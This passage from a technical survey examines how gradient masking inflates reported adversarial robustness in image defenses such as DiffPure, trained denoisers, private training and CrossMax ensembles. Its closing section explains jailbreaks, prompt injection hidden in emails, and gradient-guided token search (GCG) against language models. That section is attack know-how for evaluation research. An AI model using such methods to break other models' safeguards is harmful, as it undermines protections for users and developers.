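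*DiffBreak*, by Kassis and co-authors (2024), likewise attributes part of the robustness reported for diffusion purifiers to errors in the code that computes their gradients. A tester can catch many such errors by fixing all the random noise, shortening the purifier until ordinary backpropagation fits in memory, and checking that the evaluation code gives the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation. To find a missing Hessian term, the tester should also compare the gradient with finite differences, because ordinary backpropagation with the wrong setting would leave out the same term.

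Kassis and co-authors also developed a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across the image and limits them by how similar the result looks to the original, not by a fixed norm. If this attack succeeds, it can show that DiffPure is unsafe against changes people would hardly notice. Its results don't lower any of the figures in the table, because it may change individual pixels by more than 8/255. Its success also isn't evidence of gradient masking, because an attack with a different limit can succeed even if every earlier gradient was correct.

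### Whether the rest is real

Much of the remaining 46% accuracy doesn't seem to be an effect of bad gradients. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of noise draws to 40, accuracy was 45.64%. When they instead doubled the number of attack steps to 400, it was 46.16%. Both are practically unchanged.

They also varied the number of denoising steps. With DDIM, a denoising method that adds no fresh noise along the way, the purifier kept 41.21% accuracy with 100 steps and 41.41% with one. If the long computation had been damaging the gradient, the one-step version should have been much easier to attack, because a gradient through one pass of the network is unlikely to vanish or explode and needs no approximation to fit in memory.

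Liu and colleagues argue that DiffPure's remaining accuracy comes mainly from the attacker being unable to predict its noise, and that DiffPure removes adversarial changes rather poorly. To test this, they gave the attacker the exact random values the defense would use. The table shows the results for a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion model, under the 20-step attack.

| What the attacker knows in advance | Accuracy |
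|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

The DDIM version uses random noise only at the start, and it lost nearly all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. If the main benefit came from burying the attack in noise, as in the original theory, knowing the noise in advance shouldn't have mattered so much.

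These results show that unpredictability matters, but they don't show whether a defense can rely on it. Unpredictability gave real protection in the coin-flip example, but not with resizing and padding, where a single change worked on nearly every pattern. It protects DiffPure only if no single change within the budget can fool most of its random purifications.

Liu and colleagues looked for a single image change that would work for all of DiffPure's noise by averaging the attack direction over 128 sets of noise. This change raised the loss less than one tailored to a single known set. They conclude that no vulnerable direction works for all the noise. This evidence is weak because they tested 128 images and used only one gradient step for each change, and a longer search might find a change that works.

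The flat results with more draws and more steps are better evidence, but they show only that one kind of attack has stopped improving. Sitawarin and colleagues' tuned defense also held up well on Imagenette against PGD with averaged, exact gradients, until they changed the attack's loss and added momentum. None of the DiffPure results in the table come from an attack with those changes.

Adding more noise does seem to raise the measured accuracy. Liu and colleagues inserted an extra random correction into each denoising step, and DiffPure's accuracy under their 20-step attack rose from 55.96% to 59.77%. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.26% to 85.25%, which fits the trade-off between robustness and invariance that Gao and colleagues described. Part of the gain under attack may have come from a noisier gradient that the short attack couldn't average out.

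Liu and colleagues' other improvement comes more clearly from the purifier itself. They trained the diffusion model to remove adversarial changes, which raised accuracy under the 200-step attack from 48.93% to 55.76%. In tests on smaller diffusion models, the training also helped when the attacker knew all the noise, so at least some of the benefit didn't depend on hiding the noise from the attacker.

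DiffPure classifies an image after a single random purification, so its 46% accuracy is an average over noise as well as over images. An attacker may therefore succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. If the defense classifies a particular attacked image correctly nine times out of ten, an attacker who can submit it ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A majority vote over many purifications would correct the occasional errors on that image, but it wouldn't help with an image that the defense usually gets wrong. Lee and Kim found that combining several purifications raised accuracy on ordinary images and left robust accuracy about the same.

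## A differentiable denoiser that masks gradients by accident

DiffPure's gradient is hard to compute because the denoising network runs a hundred times, but a denoiser can mask gradients even if it runs only once, with no randomness and no rounding. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put such a denoiser in front of ordinary image classifiers and trained it briefly. Standard gradient attacks then almost completely failed, although an attack that ignored the denoiser succeeded on every test image.

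### A denoiser with a shortcut

The denoiser, called DnCNN, is a stack of convolutional layers with a skip connection that carries the input straight to the output. The layers only have to compute a correction r(x), so the denoiser's output is

f(x) = x + r(x)

If g is the gradient of the loss at the classifier's input, the gradient that reaches the original pixels is

∇ₓL = g + Jᵀg

where J is the Jacobian of the correction. The first term is the gradient an attacker would have without the denoiser, and the skip connection delivers it at full strength. Designers of deep networks use skip connections for exactly this reason, to keep gradients from vanishing.

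Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser, using adversarial examples generated with PGD. They used a tiny learning rate of around 10⁻⁶ and trained for at most one pass through the data, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 normally takes dozens. This method produced the same effect on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with every classifier they tried, including vision transformers.

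The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255, with 500 test images and 99% confidence intervals. In the last two columns, the system picks one of three networks at random each time it receives an image. A dash means the team reported no result.

| Attack | One network | One network with denoiser | Three networks | Three networks with denoisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 ± 3% | 91 ± 3% | 92 ± 3% | 91 ± 4% |
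| PGD, 50 steps | 0% | 88 ± 4% | 2 ± 2% | 89 ± 4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | – | 75 ± 5% | – | – |
| Square | 1 ± 0% | 1 ± 1% | 76 ± 5% | 74 ± 5% |
| PGD with finite differences, 10 steps | 3 ± 2% | 5 ± 2% | 66 ± 6% | 64 ± 5% |
| PGD treating the denoiser as the identity | – | 0% | – | 3 ± 2% |

With a single network, the denoiser made the gradient nearly useless but left the loss as informative as before. Finite-difference PGD reduced accuracy to 5% with ten steps from one starting point, while standard PGD reduced it only to 88% with 50 steps from each of five starting points. Finite differences are normally the weaker method. On a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training and no denoiser, they reduced accuracy to 53%, while standard PGD reduced it to 42%.

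The attack in the last row is a form of BPDA that computes its gradient on the bare classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that leaving the real defense out of the forward pass can ruin such an attack. Here the omission did not weaken the attack, presumably because the denoiser barely changes the image.

The denoiser showed the same impossible pattern as the ballot readers. Accuracy under gradient attack fell slowly as the budget grew and stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture.

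Running the full standard version of AutoAttack on the single network would have revealed the problem, because the package includes the Square attack. The package's gradient attacks alone would not have been enough, even though one of them, FAB, had a reputation for withstanding gradient masking.

### Why a random choice defeated the Square attack

The Square attack keeps a random patch only if the patch raises the loss, so the old and new losses must be comparable. When the system picks one of three networks at random for each query, two queries reach the same network only one time in three.

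Suppose the three networks have losses of 0.5, 1 and 2 on the current image, and a good patch would raise each by 0.05. If the attack recorded its best loss so far, 2, from the third network, it will reject the good patch whenever one of the other two evaluates it. If it recorded 0.5 from the first network, it will accept almost any patch that another network evaluates, even one that lowers the loss. Most comparisons therefore measure the difference between networks rather than the effect of the patch. Finite differences have the same problem because they also subtract one loss from another. AutoAttack probably makes the problem worse by stopping after a single wrong answer.

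Each PGD step follows the gradient of whichever network the system picks, rather than comparing losses. Boytsov and colleagues found that networks of the same design share many adversarial examples, so steps computed on different networks mostly reinforce each other. PGD therefore reduced the three plain networks to 2% accuracy even without averaging its gradients. Adding the denoisers removed this remaining weakness. Combining the Square attack with AutoAttack's gradient attacks, averaged over random draws, still left 70% accuracy, although the attack that ignored the denoisers left 3%.

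On ImageNet, by contrast, choosing randomly among three plain ResNet-18 networks gave no protection against the Square attack. Accuracy on 200 images fell to 2%, the same as with one network. Adding a denoiser to each network raised accuracy under attack to 48%. This is probably because the three plain networks were copies of the same pretrained model, so the random choice made no difference until each copy had its own denoiser.

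On CIFAR-10, three vision transformers with denoisers scored 74% under the combined attack, slightly above the 71.1% of the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, but developers can run AutoAttack on them privately. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints a warning and suggests its version for random defenses, which contains only gradient attacks.

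### AutoAttack ranked the defenses backwards

The gap grew when the team used adversarially trained classifiers. They trained these at three different budgets, added denoisers, and attacked random ensembles of three at 8/255. For the adaptive attack, they built adversarial examples on the classifiers without the denoisers and then ran them through the complete system.

| Budget used to train the classifiers | No attack | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
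|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8 ± 2.5% | 18.2 ± 3.6% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 89.0 ± 2.8% | 35.6 ± 4.3% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 80.2 ± 3.5% | 45.2 ± 4.4% |

AutoAttack ranked the three ensembles in the opposite order to the adaptive attack. A developer who relied on it would have chosen the ensemble trained at 2/255, which was probably the least robust. The paper describes its intervals as 99% intervals, but for 500 images their widths are closer to those of 95% intervals. This hardly matters when the two attacks' results differ by more than 70 points.

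Even without a random choice, the full AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of a network trained at 2/255. Its gradient attacks lowered accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.4%, and its Square attack then lowered it to 41.0%. The adaptive attack lowered accuracy to 15.2%. Adversarial training probably made the classifier harder to fool with Square's random patches, even though adversarial examples were still easy to find with a good gradient.

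These results could mean that AutoAttack doesn't work on random ensembles. To check, Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles without denoisers from three networks: a ResNet-152, a WideResNet-28-10 and a vision transformer. They chose very different designs so that adversarial examples would be less likely to work on all three. The networks were adversarially trained at the same three budgets.

| Training budget | Average of the separate networks, PGD | Ensemble, PGD | Ensemble, AutoAttack |
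|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30 ± 2% | 64 ± 6% | 29 ± 5% |
| 4/255 | 47 ± 2% | 67 ± 5% | 42 ± 6% |
| 8/255 | 52 ± 3% | 64 ± 6% | 47 ± 6% |

Ordinary PGD did badly against these ensembles, but AutoAttack lowered their accuracy to slightly below the average for the separate networks. That is about as well as one could expect, because an attacker who must use the same image against all three networks has a harder task than one who can tailor an image to each. AutoAttack can therefore handle a random choice between networks when their gradients are sound, so the denoisers are the most likely reason it failed before.

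### Explanations that don't fit

The denoiser has no rounding step, randomness or long loop, so the usual causes of obfuscated gradients don't apply. Boytsov and colleagues also checked for numerical errors by recording gradients during 50-step PGD attacks on a ResNet-152, with and without the denoiser. They found no infinite or undefined values. Only 10% to 30% of the gradient values were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, and 99% were below 2,000, so the gradient hadn't overflowed, and it hadn't vanished or rounded to zero as it had in the ballot readers.

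They did find one difference, which they didn't consider an anomaly. With the denoiser, the most extreme gradient values were 10 to 100 times larger. This may be a clue, because a correction can be tiny and still have a steep slope. Suppose an image is a single number and the correction is

r(x) = 0.001 · sin(5000x)

This changes the brightness by at most a quarter of one level out of 256. The ripple's slope is 5 · cos(5000x), so the slope of the whole denoiser varies between −4 and 6 and is negative at 44% of points. At those points, an attacker who follows the gradient moves the wrong way. Treating the denoiser as the identity gives a slope of 1, which is correct over any distance much longer than one ripple. Finite differences between points several ripples apart would also be about right.

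Ripples of this kind would explain why both of those attacks worked and PGD failed. They would also explain why the skip connection didn't help, since it preserves the first term of the gradient but doesn't limit the second. The actual cause is still unknown, but plotting the loss along a short line, which exposed the jumps in k-WTA networks, would be a good way to test this explanation.

The classifier was frozen and the denoiser could change only slightly, which left little room to move the decision boundary. Spoiling the gradient may therefore have been the easiest way to lower the training loss. Other forms of masking learned in training, such as label leaking and catastrophic overfitting, typically come from training against single-step attacks, whereas this denoiser was trained against PGD.

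Placing a denoiser in front of a frozen classifier can also give genuine robustness. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) combines this layout with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The denoiser makes the noisy copies easier for the classifier to recognise. The resulting robustness guarantee is proved without relying on any attack, so gradient masking can't inflate it.

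### Training for privacy can also mask gradients

Boytsov and colleagues found only one earlier case of a fully differentiable convolutional network becoming more resistant to PGD because of how it was trained. The training was meant to protect privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any training outcome only slightly. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each training example can affect the weights and then adds noise. With b examples in a batch, each step uses

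(1/b) · (Σᵢ clip(gᵢ, C) + σC · z)

where gᵢ is the gradient for one example, this time with respect to the weights. The clip function shortens gᵢ to length C if it is longer, z is normally distributed noise, and σ sets the noise level. Since C also multiplies the noise, a looser limit means more noise. All of this happens during training, and the finished network is deterministic.

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found that private training usually made networks less robust. On MNIST, an ordinary network kept 80.4% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1, while a private one kept 60.9%. But when they raised C to 3 or more, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method stopped falling as the attack budget grew, and it levelled off at higher values for larger C. They interpreted this as a real gain in robustness and suggested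 that the noise had helped training escape poor solutions. However, their evidence came from a single-step attack, and an attack that stops improving with a larger budget is a warning sign of gradient masking.

In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) reproduced the plateau with PGD on a small convolutional network and then tried other attacks. The boundary attack uses only the network's predicted labels. It starts from an image the network gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. The table gives its success rate on 1,000 MNIST digits for changes with a Euclidean length of at most 1. The last column shows the length that Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack needed to succeed every time.

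| Training | Boundary attack succeeds | Length needed by Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 1.20 |
| Private, σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 1.37 |
| Private, σ = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% | 0.29 |
| Private, σ = 2, C = 5 | 95.3% | 1.34 |

The network with C = 10 had seemed to withstand PGD, yet the boundary attack fooled it on almost every digit. The network with C = 5 looked more robust than the ordinary network under Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the boundary attack succeeded on it five times as often as on the ordinary one. One common check for masking is whether an attack with no limit on the change reaches a 100% success rate. This network passed, because Carlini and Wagner's attack eventually succeeded on every image.

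Most of this network's gradients were zero, and the rest were extremely large. The cause may be partly numerical. Boenisch and colleagues cite an earlier finding that private training can make the activations of ReLU networks explode. Very large activations could saturate the softmax, as in the ballot readers.

Private training weakened both network designs, but masking concealed the damage under PGD in only one of them. The other, an older convolutional design called LeNet, showed no plateau under PGD after the same private training. The boundary attack succeeded against it 65.2% of the time at σ = 2 and C = 10, compared with 27.5% for the ordinarily trained LeNet.

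### Whether private training can improve robustness

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that the earlier studies used poor training settings. They recommend a small C and a carefully chosen learning rate. On CIFAR-10, they privately trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, which kept 68.9% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. The best comparable network trained without privacy kept 53.6%. With settings chosen for accuracy on ordinary images, the private network kept only 0.16%.

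All their attacks used gradients, so masking could account for some of the improvement, but there are reasons to think it doesn't account for much. Accuracy fell to 1.2% when the budget rose to 16/255, and most of the network was an ordinary pretrained model that private training hadn't changed. The boundary attack in the earlier study also gives a little independent support. When Boenisch and colleagues allowed changes of length 2, it succeeded on 70.9% of digits for the private network with C = 1 and on 83.2% for the ordinary one, though the private network had no such advantage at length 1.

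The benefit may not extend to networks in which every layer is trained privately. Bu and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 this way on photographs of faces, and its accuracy under PGD at 2/255 was about 1%, the same as that of a network trained without privacy.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, approach the question mathematically. They show that the noise in DP-SGD makes a simple convolutional network learn random features unrelated to the correct class. This adds an error to the adversarial loss that grows in proportion to

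√T · d · σₙ

where T is the number of training steps, d is the size of the input and σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise. The result concerns the true worst-case loss, so it doesn't depend on how well any attack performs. It also doesn't necessarily contradict Bu and Zhang, whose own theory covers linear classifiers and attributes the gain in robustness to clipping, leaving the noise aside. Clipping may help robustness while noise harms it, in which case the result would depend on the balance between them.

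## Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which masks gradients in several ways

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense from 2024, combines several parts that can each interfere with a gradient attack, whereas Boytsov and colleagues' denoiser masked gradients on its own. The defense adds random noise to the input, takes votes from many layers of the network, and combines them with a rule that ignores extreme scores. In its first tests it matched or beat the best adversarially trained models. Its designers also made the unusual argument that attacks on the model produced recognisable pictures of the class the attacker wanted. A later attack removed most of the measured robustness, though a bug in that attack at first made the defense look weaker than it was.

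### Blurred copies and votes from many layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) attributes adversarial examples to a mismatch between how people and networks classify images. When a person looks at a cat, their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps, called microsaccades, and see less detail towards the edge of the visual field. The brain therefore receives a stream of slightly different, partly blurred views rather than a single still image.

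The defense imitates this by shrinking a 32 by 32 pixel image to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4, enlarging the copies back to full size, and stacking all four versions into one input. Each version gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels in each direction, and small random changes in contrast and colour. In the experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 for pixel values between 0 and 1, more than six times the usual attack budget of 8/255.

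The votes come from probes, simple linear classifiers that Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained on the activations of each layer. When they attacked the final output of a ResNet-152, only the predictions of probes near the end of the network changed. If the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the probes on earlier layers still mostly classified it as a dog. Attacks on an early layer mainly fooled other early layers. Fooling many layers at once should therefore be harder, but each of these attacks targeted one layer, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder.

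### A vote that discounts outliers

An ordinary ensemble averages its members' logits, so one member with an extreme score can decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed a different rule, CrossMax, inspired by the Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three predictors score an image of a dog, and an attacker has badly fooled the third.

| Predictor | Dog | Cat | Car |
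|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 20 |
| Average | 5.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The average gives the wrong answer, "car". CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from its row, so that no predictor dominates just because its scores are large. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from its column and takes the median of each column.

| Predictor | Dog | Cat | Car |
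|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after the first subtraction | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| 2, after the first subtraction | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| 3, after the first subtraction | −16 | −18 | 0 |
| 1, after both | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2, after both | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| 3, after both | −16 | −16 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | −2 | −5 |

Dog wins, and it would still win if the third predictor had given car a score of 200. When the predictors are layers of one network, the defense uses the third-highest score instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

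### Results near the top of the leaderboard

Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-152 networks without adversarial training. They then attacked the networks using AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The strongest model applied CrossMax twice, first across the layers of each network and then across three separately trained networks.

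| Model | CIFAR-10, attacked images | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's count | CIFAR-100, attacked images | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy multi-resolution input only | 41.44% | 21.88% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| With votes from the layers | 53.12% | 43.75% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| Three such networks | 71.88% | 68.75% | 48.16% | 37.32% |

The best adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The defense appeared to come close to the record on CIFAR-10 and beat it by more than five points on CIFAR-100, using much less training compute. Adding some adversarial training raised the defense's scores to 78.13% and 51.28%.

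These headline figures appear to come from running the attacked images through the network again, with new random noise. The accuracy measured during AutoAttack is lower, probably because it counts an attack as successful after a single wrong answer, as in the DiffPure tests. On CIFAR-100, the defense beats the record only by the higher figure. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so the 71.88% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

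Fort and Lakshminarayanan generated the training images with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, so the adversarially trained versions may also have the masking that single-step training can cause.

### What the voting rule does to the gradient

In the example, an attacker might want the network to answer cat. The final score for cat is −2, and it comes from both of the first two predictors:

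(3 − 7) − (4 − 6) = −2

The first bracket is predictor 2's gap between cat and dog, and the second is predictor 1's. Following the gradient to raise this score pushes predictor 2 towards cat but pushes predictor 1 *away* from cat. If the attacker follows it until both gaps are −3, the score reaches 0 and ties with dog, even though both predictors still score dog three points above cat. The score can't go any higher, because no score is above 0 after the second subtraction.

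A better attack would raise cat's score in both predictors together, and an increase of just over 3 in each would make cat win. But the first 2 points of that increase don't change cat's final score, because the second subtraction cancels whatever the two predictors have in common. The gradient is therefore zero in this direction, even though it is positive in another direction that doesn't lead to a successful attack.

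Real ensembles have more voters, some of which already misclassify the original image, so the cancellation will be less exact. The deciding voter also changes as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as an advantage and compared it to a game of cat and mouse, but a gradient computed for one deciding voter becomes outdated when another replaces it.

The remedy is to compute the gradient on an ordinary average of the predictors, so the attack gains from raising the wrong class's score in every one. Jordan, in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, did this with ten separately trained models. The CrossMax ensemble kept 77.8% accuracy when PGD attacked it directly. When Jordan attacked the plain average of the same ten models and gave the resulting images to CrossMax, its accuracy fell to 2.2%, against 2.4% for the plain average, so CrossMax had added almost no robustness on these models.

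The plain average still classified 78.4% of the images from the direct attack correctly, so the attack had failed to find changes that would have fooled even an undefended ensemble. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own test of ten ResNet-18s had shown a smaller benefit, with 22% accuracy for CrossMax and 4% for a plain median at 4/255. Jordan suggests that the stronger attack used in that test, a version of APGD, partly overcame the masking.

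### Removing one obstacle at a time

The noise and random shifts cause a separate problem for attackers. They make the gradient vary from one run to the next, which also weakened attacks on random pruning and resizing. If each of the four copies can shift by up to three whole pixels in any direction, each has 49 possible positions, and together they have about 5.8 million combinations. The attacker can again average gradients over many random draws.

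But each remedy solves only one of the two problems. Averaging over the noise, as AutoAttack's random version does, gives an accurate estimate of CrossMax's gradient, but that gradient is misleading. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average gives a better gradient that is still noisy. Boytsov and colleagues' randomly chosen denoisers were hard to attack for a similar reason.

This weakens the check for masking in the original paper. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model and replaced the last step of CrossMax with an average. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, and it was 40.62% when they also left out both subtractions. They argued that accidental masking would have caused a more severe loss. But the model without the subtractions still had random input and single-step adversarial training, so its 40.62% could have been inflated too. A loss of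 17 to 19 points from changing only how the votes are combined is also roughly what one would expect if CrossMax caused part of the masking.

### An attack that exceeded its own budget

In November 2024, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) reported that the defense's randomness and its way of combining votes caused severe gradient masking. The team attacked the publicly released model with standard adaptive methods and, in the first version of the paper, reported robust accuracy near zero.

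That figure was wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error to a loop around the PGD attack. Within each round, the code correctly kept the image within 8/255 of its starting point. But the next round started from the attacked image, so the total change could grow by up to 8/255 each round. Fort measured a largest change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. The default was 20 rounds, which allowed changes of up to 160/255, and some of the attacked images were visibly covered in noise.

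This bug made the defence look less robust than it was, which is the opposite of what gradient masking does. Measured accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack stays within the budget. Comparing each finished image with the original would have caught the mistake. Zhang confirmed the error to Fort in December 2024, and Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later.

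In February 2025 the team published a corrected version under a new title. With the budget enforced, the attack lowered accuracy on the released model as follows.

| Dataset | Before the adaptive attack | After it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

Most of the apparent robustness was therefore still due to weak attacks, but the remaining accuracies of 11% and 14% are clearly above the near-zero accuracy of an undefended network. Forcing an attacker to fool several layers may give some real protection, though a better attack could still lower these figures.

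Fort objects that the released model was only a quick demonstration. For a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, he reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under adaptive attacks that stay within the perturbation budget. This supports his claim that the defense has non-trivial robustness, but it is less than half of the 48% in the original paper and well below the 42.67% of the best adversarially trained model. The two sides therefore now disagree much less than the titles of their papers suggest.

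### Attacks that look like pictures

The original paper's most striking evidence was visual. Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed a photograph of a pear step by step until their model classified it as an apple, and the attack drew an edge down the middle that turned the pear into two apples. In a picture of a cloud, the attack turned the white of the cloud into snow on a mountain. It made an elephant green and spiky to get it classified as a dinosaur. When they started from a plain grey square, the attack drew recognisable objects, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produced noise.

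They inferred robustness from this using what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which says that a model whose adversarial attacks usually make sense to people will also be robust. Earlier research gave them good reason to think so. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe how attacks on adversarially trained networks produce images that resemble the target class, and report the same effect under randomized smoothing, which makes networks provably robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse by training networks to have gradients that make sense to people, which made them significantly more robust.

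Zhang and colleagues caution that meaningful gradients don't necessarily imply robustness. They cite Ganz and colleagues, whose experiments mostly point the other way. A stronger reason for caution is that a gradient can make sense to a person without leading to the smallest change that fools the model. Suppose that, at a budget of 64/255, an attack can make a picture of a bicycle look like a snake and the model classifies it as one, but a faint, meaningless pattern causes the same classification at 5/255. The model isn't robust at 8/255. If noise and CrossMax hide the faint pattern from the attack, the tester sees only the visible change.

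This worry applies to the paper because its attacks had large budgets. The pear and the elephant come from attacks that could change each pixel by up to 128/255, sixteen times the standard limit, and the paper's own bicycle became a snake at 64/255. These pictures show what the model responds to when the changes are large, but robust accuracy depends on the worst change within a much smaller limit.

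The design of the input also makes the gradient look more like a picture. Let Rᵣ be the operation that shrinks the image to r by r pixels and enlarges it again, and let gᵣ be the gradient of the loss at that copy. Ignoring the random changes, the gradient at the original pixels is

∇ₓL = R₃₂ᵀg₃₂ + R₁₆ᵀg₁₆ + R₈ᵀg₈ + R₄ᵀg₄

Each value in the 4 by 4 copy represents a block of 64 pixels, so the last term spreads every slope over at least that area. The coarse copies add broad, smooth shapes to the gradient whether or not the classifier is robust.

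Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed this themselves elsewhere in the paper. They attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers, none of which had been made robust. They built the change to the image as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, with random shifts and noise during the search. The attack produced pictures that people could recognise, and GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced identified all eight examples they were shown. The pictures therefore came from the way the attack searched, and the defense builds much the same search into the model.

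*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) gives another reason to think that a clearer gradient image doesn't always mean a more distant decision boundary. It attributes meaningful gradients to a model's robustness to changes that move an image off the data manifold, and distinguishes weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, which affect the gradients differently.

Fort has since used the same kind of images to make a different argument, that an attack shouldn't count as a failure of the model if it changes what people see. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images that had fooled the defense within the 8/255 budget, along with a short list of possible classes. Most people called the attacked house a road, as the model did, and the attacked sea a mountain.

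The principle is reasonable, since the budget is only a rough stand-in for changes that people ignore. But two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence, particularly when the images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Fort also doesn't report how the audience classified the unaltered versions. If such cases were common, they would also lower the scores of adversarially trained networks, and the best of those still classified 42.67% of CIFAR-100 images correctly at the same budget.

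## Language model defenses and the failure of gradient-guided prompt search

Gradient attacks are less reliable on text than on images, even against undefended models. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole token, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of that replacement.

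Tests of language model defenses mostly cover two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. Researchers report the attack success rate, so a low rate makes a defense look strong. Many developers have reported rates near zero for defenses that later attacks broke more than 90% of the time. Most of that gap seems to come from the original tests' use of fixed prompt lists and weak searches, and there is little evidence that the defenses masked gradients.

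### Why the gradient misjudges a swap

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker's loss is low when the model is likely to give the reply the attacker wants. It changes smoothly with the embeddings and has an exact gradient, but only certain embeddings belong to real tokens. If the current token has embedding e and a candidate has embedding e′, the gradient gives the estimate

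L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L(e)

This is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the slope at e stays the same all the way to e′.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, a and b, and the loss is (a − 1)² + b². The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0). The attacker can choose between two other tokens.

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
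|---|---|---|
| Token A, at (1, 0.5) | −2 | −0.75 |
| Token B, at (3, 2) | −6 | +7 |

The estimate ranks B well ahead of A, although B makes the loss much worse. It also implies that B would bring the loss down to −5, which is impossible because this loss is never negative. B ranks higher because it is far from the token it replaces. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes the flaw as mixing up how well a swap lines up with the gradient and how far it moves.

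An attacker modifying an image could take a small step instead. Moving to (0.1, 0) should lower the loss by 0.2 and actually lowers it by 0.19, but no token has that embedding. Rounding pixel values causes less trouble because neighbouring brightness levels are almost the same input to a classifier, while even the nearest token may mean something quite different.

The gradient in this example is correct and hasn't vanished or exploded, but it describes a much smaller neighbourhood than the one the attacker has to search. The same problem occurs in k-WTA networks, but here it is caused by the input, not by a defense.

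Measurements on real models show that the gradient gives only a rough estimate. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), the swap ranked first by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time, though the best swap was in the top ten 58% of the time. *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking with the true ranking, using a score where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The score was 0.044, and it rose to 0.285 when the ranking penalised distant tokens. These results are compatible because a ranking can be nearly random overall and still put the best swap near the top fairly often.

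The most widely used text attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG; Zou et al., 2023), accounts for these errors. *GlitchMiner* (2024) explains that an older method, HotFlip, used the single substitution the gradient ranked highest. GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, then computes the true loss of many candidates. In the example, that check would choose A over B.

The shortlist can still leave out good swaps. *ADAPT* (2026) found that swaps with the best estimates accounted for more than their share of the real improvements, but many other improvements came from swaps with unremarkable estimates. The estimate also favoured certain common tokens and undervalued others. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient with a predicted one and notes that the prediction needn't be exact, since the final choice depends on the true loss.

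### Searches that missed known answers

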